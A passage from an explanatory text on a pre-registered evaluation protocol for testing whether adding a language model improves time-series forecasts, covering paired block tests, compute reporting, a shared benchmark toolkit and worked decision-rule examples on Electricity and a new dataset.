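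After tuning, the team trains each model five times from different random seeds and reports the average error and how much the errors vary. The closed-form regression needs only one run.

Before looking at the test data, the team names MSE at T = 96 as the main measure. It also reports MASE, CRPS and results at longer horizons, but doesn't base the decision on them. At T = 720, the Electricity test period has only seven non-overlapping windows of that length.

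**Paired test.** Because neighbouring windows overlap, the team divides the test period into two-week blocks. Electricity has 15 complete blocks and the new dataset has 17. Each block has 336 hours, which gives 241 windows whose 96 forecast hours all lie within the block. For each block b, the team calculates d_b, the average error of the full system minus that of the version without the language model. If d̄ is the mean of these differences, s their standard deviation and B the number of blocks, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

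d̄ ± t × s/√B,

where t is 2.145 for 15 blocks and 2.120 for 17. Pairing helps because a difficult fortnight raises both models' errors and largely cancels out of the difference. The interval is approximate, since neighbouring blocks can still resemble each other.

**Compute report.** The team lists the hours and type of hardware used for tuning and final training, the number of trained and total parameters, the memory needed, the time per 1,000 forecasts, and the resources used to collect and process text. The 102-million-parameter foundation model in *$t_0$* took 28 hours to train on four H100 processors. In the ablation study described earlier, Time-LLM took 50 hours to train for one horizon on Weather. The hardware and tasks differ, but the comparison shows that adapting a language model to one dataset can take about as much computation as pretraining a small foundation model.

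Shared software makes a protocol like this easier to repeat. *TSFLAB* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) released a collection of 323 forecasting models and 93 datasets for AI coding agents. One program runs all the models with the same data splits and error measures, and it saves the settings, seeds, software versions and data versions. The team had an agent test eight models, including DLinear and PatchTST, on two new datasets. The agent completed 42 of 48 tasks with TSFLab and 26 when it had to write everything from scratch. TSFLab can enforce a protocol, but researchers still have to select the right controls and give every model a fair search.

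The team decides in advance that a gain below 2 per cent is too small to justify using a language model. It accepts a claim if the average gain is at least 2 per cent and the confidence interval excludes zero. The first three claims must meet this standard on both datasets. For the first claim, the team measures the gain against the baseline with the lowest validation error, because choosing the best baseline on the test data would make the comparison too strict. For the fourth, the system must beat both the version without text and the version with the wrong text. If the whole interval lies within 2 per cent of zero, the team reports no useful difference, and it treats any other result as inconclusive.

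Suppose that on Electricity the full system has an MSE of 0.130, the version without the language model has 0.133, and the differences across 15 blocks have a standard deviation of 0.004. The gain is 2.3 per cent, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.0052 to −0.0008, so the result on Electricity meets the rule. If the true gain were 0.003, the same test would detect it only about three times in four.

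Suppose the errors on the new dataset are 0.209 and 0.210 and the standard deviation is 0.006. The interval then runs from −0.0041 to 0.0021, or from a gain of 1.9 per cent to a loss of 1.0 per cent. The language model makes no useful difference there, so the team has to reject the claim that it helps in general. The gain on Electricity could be real but specific to that dataset, or the language model may have learned something about Electricity during pretraining. Testing both versions on recent readings from similar customers would help distinguish these explanations.
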